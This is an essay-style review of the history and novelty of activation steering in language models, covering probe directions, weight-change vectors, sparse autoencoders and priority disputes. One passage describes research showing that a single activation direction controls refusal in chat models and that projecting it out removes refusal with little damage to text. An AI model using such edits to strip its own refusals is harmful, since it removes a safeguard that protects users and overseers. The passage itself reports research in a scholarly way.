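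The result holds only when there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If three quarters of them were positive and the two means stayed the same, the step would point along 0.75·(5,2) − 0.25·(2,1) = (3.25, 1.25), which is 21° from the first axis instead of 18°. Subtracting the overall average from every activation beforehand would correct this.

It also describes only the first step. As training continues, examples that the probe already classifies confidently count for less, and the direction depends more on those near the boundary. In the example, the direction ends up along (1,1), at 45°. This difference can matter in practice. In Li and colleagues' results on truthfulness, steering with the difference of means worked better than steering with the trained probe directions.

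A vector optimised on the model's output is a different case altogether. Here gradient descent starts from v = 0 and raises the probability of a desired text y when v is added. The first step is

v = η · average of ∇ₕ log p(y | h)

The gradient measures how the later layers respond to small changes in h. The formula doesn't include the means of the positive and negative examples, so there is no reason for the step to point along their difference. If the later layers in the two-dimensional example used only the first coordinate, the step would point along (1,0), while the difference of means would still be (3,1).

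Subramani and colleagues optimised their vectors in this way, and so did Hernandez and colleagues. Turner and colleagues were distinguishing their method from the methods in these papers, so the gradient-step argument doesn't remove that distinction. The two approaches also perform differently, with a large gap between trained vectors and differences of means on AxBench. But averaging wasn't new, because researchers had been averaging the activations of image models since 2015.

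### Weights or activations

In the 2023 thread, one commenter defended the distinction between weights and activations because the two methods require different amounts of computation. Task arithmetic takes many backward passes over a lot of data, whereas Activation Addition takes a forward pass on a few words. Dan H asked whether Activation Addition also performed worse. David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, agreed that a reviewer could sensibly request a direct comparison, for instance of how well each method reduces toxic text.

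Editing weights is sometimes equivalent to editing activations, as when someone stores a steering vector in a bias. In general the two differ, because what a changed weight matrix adds to the activations depends on the input. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) examines how much of a weight change is preserved when it is converted into a fixed vector.

Take a single layer that computes Wx, and suppose fine-tuning changes W by ΔW. If we apply this change with strength s, the layer computes

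(W + sΔW)x = Wx + sΔWx

The added part, sΔWx, varies with x. Replacing x in it with the average input x̄ gives sΔWx̄, a steering vector with strength s.

For example, suppose ΔW swaps the two coordinates, and the inputs are (1,0) and (3,2). With s = 1, the weight change adds (0,1) for the first input and (2,3) for the second. The average input is (2,1), so the steering vector adds (1,2) for both. This equals the average of the two changes but leaves out the difference between them.

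In a deep network, the activation needn't change in proportion to s either. Kunda and colleagues therefore take the derivative of the activation with respect to s at s = 0 and average it over many prompts. They also prove a bound on the error in terms of second derivatives, so the vector better approximates the effect of the weight change when the activation's response to s is closer to linear.

They fine-tuned three small models from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families to answer with heavy analogies, in bullet points, or in exaggerated, archaic language. They trained a separate LoRA update for each behaviour. Then they tried every combination of the three behaviours, from none to all, with 100 answers for each. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed a behaviour when it was wanted, averaged over the models:

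| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 2.1 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 27.4 |
| Vectors computed from the weight changes | 20.2 | 63.5 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| The weight changes themselves | 74.2 | 94.3 | 66.1 | 78.2 |

A second version of their method trains extra correction terms to reduce the error. This raised the vectors' average from 42.6 to 46.4 per cent, with most of the gain coming from Qwen.

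A vector computed from a weight change steered better than one computed from activations, which is good evidence that weight changes and steering vectors are related. But the vectors acted at one layer and the weight changes themselves at all of them, so comparing the two can't tell us how much of the drop from 78 to 43 per cent comes from replacing an input-dependent change with a constant one. The classifiers also checked the answers only for the style, not for quality.

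Still, the vectors can do far worse than the weight changes. In Gemma, the vectors produced analogies in only 0.5 per cent of the answers that should have had them. The weight changes must have done so in more than 22 per cent, because they averaged 74.2 per cent across the three models and neither of the other two could have exceeded 100 per cent.

Earlier results don't consistently favour changing weights or changing activations. When Wu, Yu and colleagues trained LoRA and a single steering vector on the same examples, LoRA did better in Gemma 2 2B and worse in the larger models. So jsteinhardt seems right that the same algebra works on both weights and activations, but wrong if this means the choice makes little difference to the results. Computing vectors from weight changes also loses the low compute requirements that Turner and colleagues valued, because someone has to fine-tune the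 model first. Kunda and colleagues name this as a limitation.

Even task arithmetic's priority is disputed. A commenter in the 2023 thread noted that users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, two months before the task arithmetic paper came out. Dan H replied that such papers take months to write and that researchers usually judge priority by when the full paper appears. Otherwise, he argued, everyone would rush out fragments to claim priority.

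### The wider charge of reinvention

The dispute over steering is part of a broader complaint about interpretability research motivated by AI safety. In a 2023 series of posts, Stephen Casper argued that researchers in this area had become isolated from neighbouring fields and had reinvented or renamed some of their work, including research on disentangled representations. In their 2024 paper "Mechanistic?", Saphra and Wiegreffe traced part of the problem to a split between communities. They wrote that an older community was already studying the internals of language models when a newer one adopted the term "mechanistic". They also argued that the word sometimes describes a method and sometimes just the group a researcher belongs to.

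In an earlier comment about posts on the forum, jsteinhardt says that when a post sounds familiar but lacks citations, he can't tell whether its author knows the earlier work and has something to add, knows it and wants to explain it better, or is "reinventing the wheel". He normally stops reading. He proposes a stronger norm that posts should name the work they build on. By contrast, *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* argues that such requirements do little to get researchers to learn the literature, and that teaching research skills or writing reviews helps more.

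In at least one clear case, a researcher developed a steering method without knowing about closely related work. The method found steering vectors without labelled examples, and in 2024 a commenter recommended work on image generators, including NoiseCLR. The researcher gladly took up the suggestion, replying that NoiseCLR was new to them and that part of its training objective matched an extension they had been considering for language models. The exchange suggests that ideas about directions were spreading slowly from image models to language models, but it isn't evidence of copying.

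A more heated dispute arose in April 2024, after Andy Arditi and colleagues posted their finding that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse requests. Dan H passed on comments from Andy Zou, who objected that the representation engineering paper "shows exactly this" and asked for a citation. Arditi at first defended the post against the objection, which he took as an accusation of duplicate work. He later called the request for a citation "highly reasonable" and said that leaving it out had been his team's fault.

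Another commenter, who had published an even earlier post on steering models out of refusing, thought the new work did add something because it removed refusal completely with much less damage to the text and studied projection in detail. Zou and colleagues had also tried projection, but found no substantial benefit for this purpose. Both sides had a point, since a paper can contribute something new without properly crediting earlier work.

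Dan H also thought the community gave the same research far more attention when it came with a story about dangerous AI or from a familiar group. He was writing about hidden backdoors in models, but the reception of the steering post may be another example. Much of the irritation in that thread was about who got the credit and the excitement rather than who did what first.

Credit has since gone to the language model papers. Kunda and colleagues (2026) begin their passage on steering methods with Activation Addition, which they credit with showing that one vector from a pair of prompts can change behaviour without gradient-based training. This is fair as a statement about language models, but they don't mention the smile vector or Deep Feature Interpolation, so a reader who started there would not learn where the technique came from.

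### Dictionary learning before sparse autoencoders

Feature steering has its own precursors. In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs, each from a few patterns out of a larger set. The learned patterns looked like short edges at various angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. A sparse autoencoder is likewise trained to rebuild a language model's activations from a few patterns out of a larger set.

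People had also applied the idea to neural networks before 2024. According to the post *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, Gabriel Goh used a related decomposition in 2017 to find meaningful directions in vision and language models, and could use them to change the generated images and text. One direction influenced whether a sentence was about one airplane or a group of them. In 2021, Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, used dictionary learning to break down the activations of BERT, an early transformer for text. In a 2023 comment on the same GPT-2-XL post, a researcher reported that directions from sparse coding were easier to interpret than single neurons, and that colleagues had found some effect from intervening on those directions.

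Both the decomposition and the idea of intervening along the resulting directions predate the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2020, GANSpace also found directions in image generators without using labels.

The encoder made sparse coding manageable for huge collections of activations, because it computes the coefficients for each input in a single pass instead of running a separate search for each one. Templeton and colleagues could therefore train dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a model that people were using. Dictionaries that large have room for features as varied as code errors, sycophancy and the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers could look for much more than the edges found in small dictionaries of image patches. This did not necessarily improve control, since simpler vectors often steered better in the later AxBench results.

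### Five claims of novelty

The answer to "Is steering new?" depends on whether the question is about the operation, the method for finding the vector, the use of steering inside language models, the discovery that it works there, or its use as a test of cause and effect.

The operation h + αv, which adds a scaled vector to a representation, is old. Mikolov and colleagues added differences between word vectors in 2013. By 2016, image researchers were adding attribute vectors with an adjustable strength, and that year Upchurch and colleagues added them to the activations of a frozen network. Turner and colleagues did not claim to have invented the operation.

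The method of finding the vector is mostly old too. Larsen and colleagues subtracted one average from another in 2015, and word2vec analogies used a single pair of words. Some members of Turner's team had done something similar with a small maze-solving network. They ran it on the same maze with and without a piece of cheese and took the difference in activations. When they subtracted this vector, the network behaved as if the cheese weren't there.

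The remaining claim is narrow: that Activation Addition was the first method to steer a language model without optimisation. But the GPT-2-XL post cites parallel work by Merullo and colleagues (2023), who also used a vector that nobody had optimised. They recorded what one MLP layer added to the residual stream when a model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in an unrelated context turned "China" into "Beijing". Activation Addition seems more distinctive for letting anyone get a vector for a broad property, such as anger, by writing two short prompts, without having to find the component that produces it.

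Before 2023, researchers had already steered language models by changing their activations, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged. Dathathri and colleagues changed GPT-2's stored keys and values in 2019, Subramani and colleagues added fixed vectors to its activations in 2022, and Hernandez and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J by adding vectors to a single token's residual stream.

The discovery that a plain difference between two prompts' activations can steer a language model has the best claim to being new. An image generator is trained to turn latent vectors into pictures, so an edited latent vector is still a normal input for it. Deep Feature Interpolation edits the activations of a network that can't produce images, so it needs a separate search for an image that matches them. GPT-2 probably never encountered the edited activations in training, yet it can still write sentences from them.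 Subramani and colleagues had already shown this with optimised vectors. But optimisation can exploit any direction that happens to work, so a plain difference is better evidence that the model already has a usable direction for the property.

*Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* also includes tests that weren't possible with the older methods. In one test, adding a vector made from "Anger" minus "Calm" before layer 20 made the completions angry. The vector was added with a strength of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations. A random vector of the same length had some effect (GPT-2 began referring to Shrek as "she"), but the text was about as coherent as before and wasn't noticeably angrier.

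They then tested whether steering was just word arithmetic done inside the network. If it were, the difference between the token embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" should work equally well. Adding that difference at layer 20 had little or no visible effect. A difference recorded just before layer 2 sometimes made the text angrier, but it seemed less effective than the layer-20 vector, even when scaled up to the same length. The layers in between had evidently computed something useful that the word vectors didn't contain. This is good evidence that activation steering isn't just word2vec, although they judged the anger by reading completions, not with a systematic score.

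They acknowledged that some of their evidence was selective. They picked the post's opening example from 30 samples and the later ones from three. They also tried for about an hour to find a vector for speaking French and failed. A commenter soon made one for the smallest GPT-2 by combining many sentences that switch from English to French, though the resulting French was barely coherent. Later experiments with hundreds of concepts and several models produced the same mixture of striking successes and failures. The discovery that steering can work was new in 2023, but nobody has shown that it works for every property.

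Using a vector as a causal test is older than the steering literature sometimes suggests. In 2015, Radford and colleagues used such a test to remove windows from generated images of bedrooms. Kim and colleagues later used concept activation vectors to measure the effect of a very small shift in a network's activations. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from BERT's activations to see whether its predictions depended on it.

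The GPT-2-XL post recommends adding vectors as a test because a probe alone can't show what information the model uses. The test is more informative in language models, which respond with open-ended text, than in models that output a single score. Anthropic found, for example, that turning up "gender bias awareness" changed answers about age as well as gender, which a test of one expected effect would have missed.

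Changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses that direction. Features often had to be pushed far beyond their normal range to have an interesting effect, and adding very different vectors can change a trait by about the same amount. Testing at ordinary strength, or removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears, gives better evidence. The earlier researchers were already using both methods.
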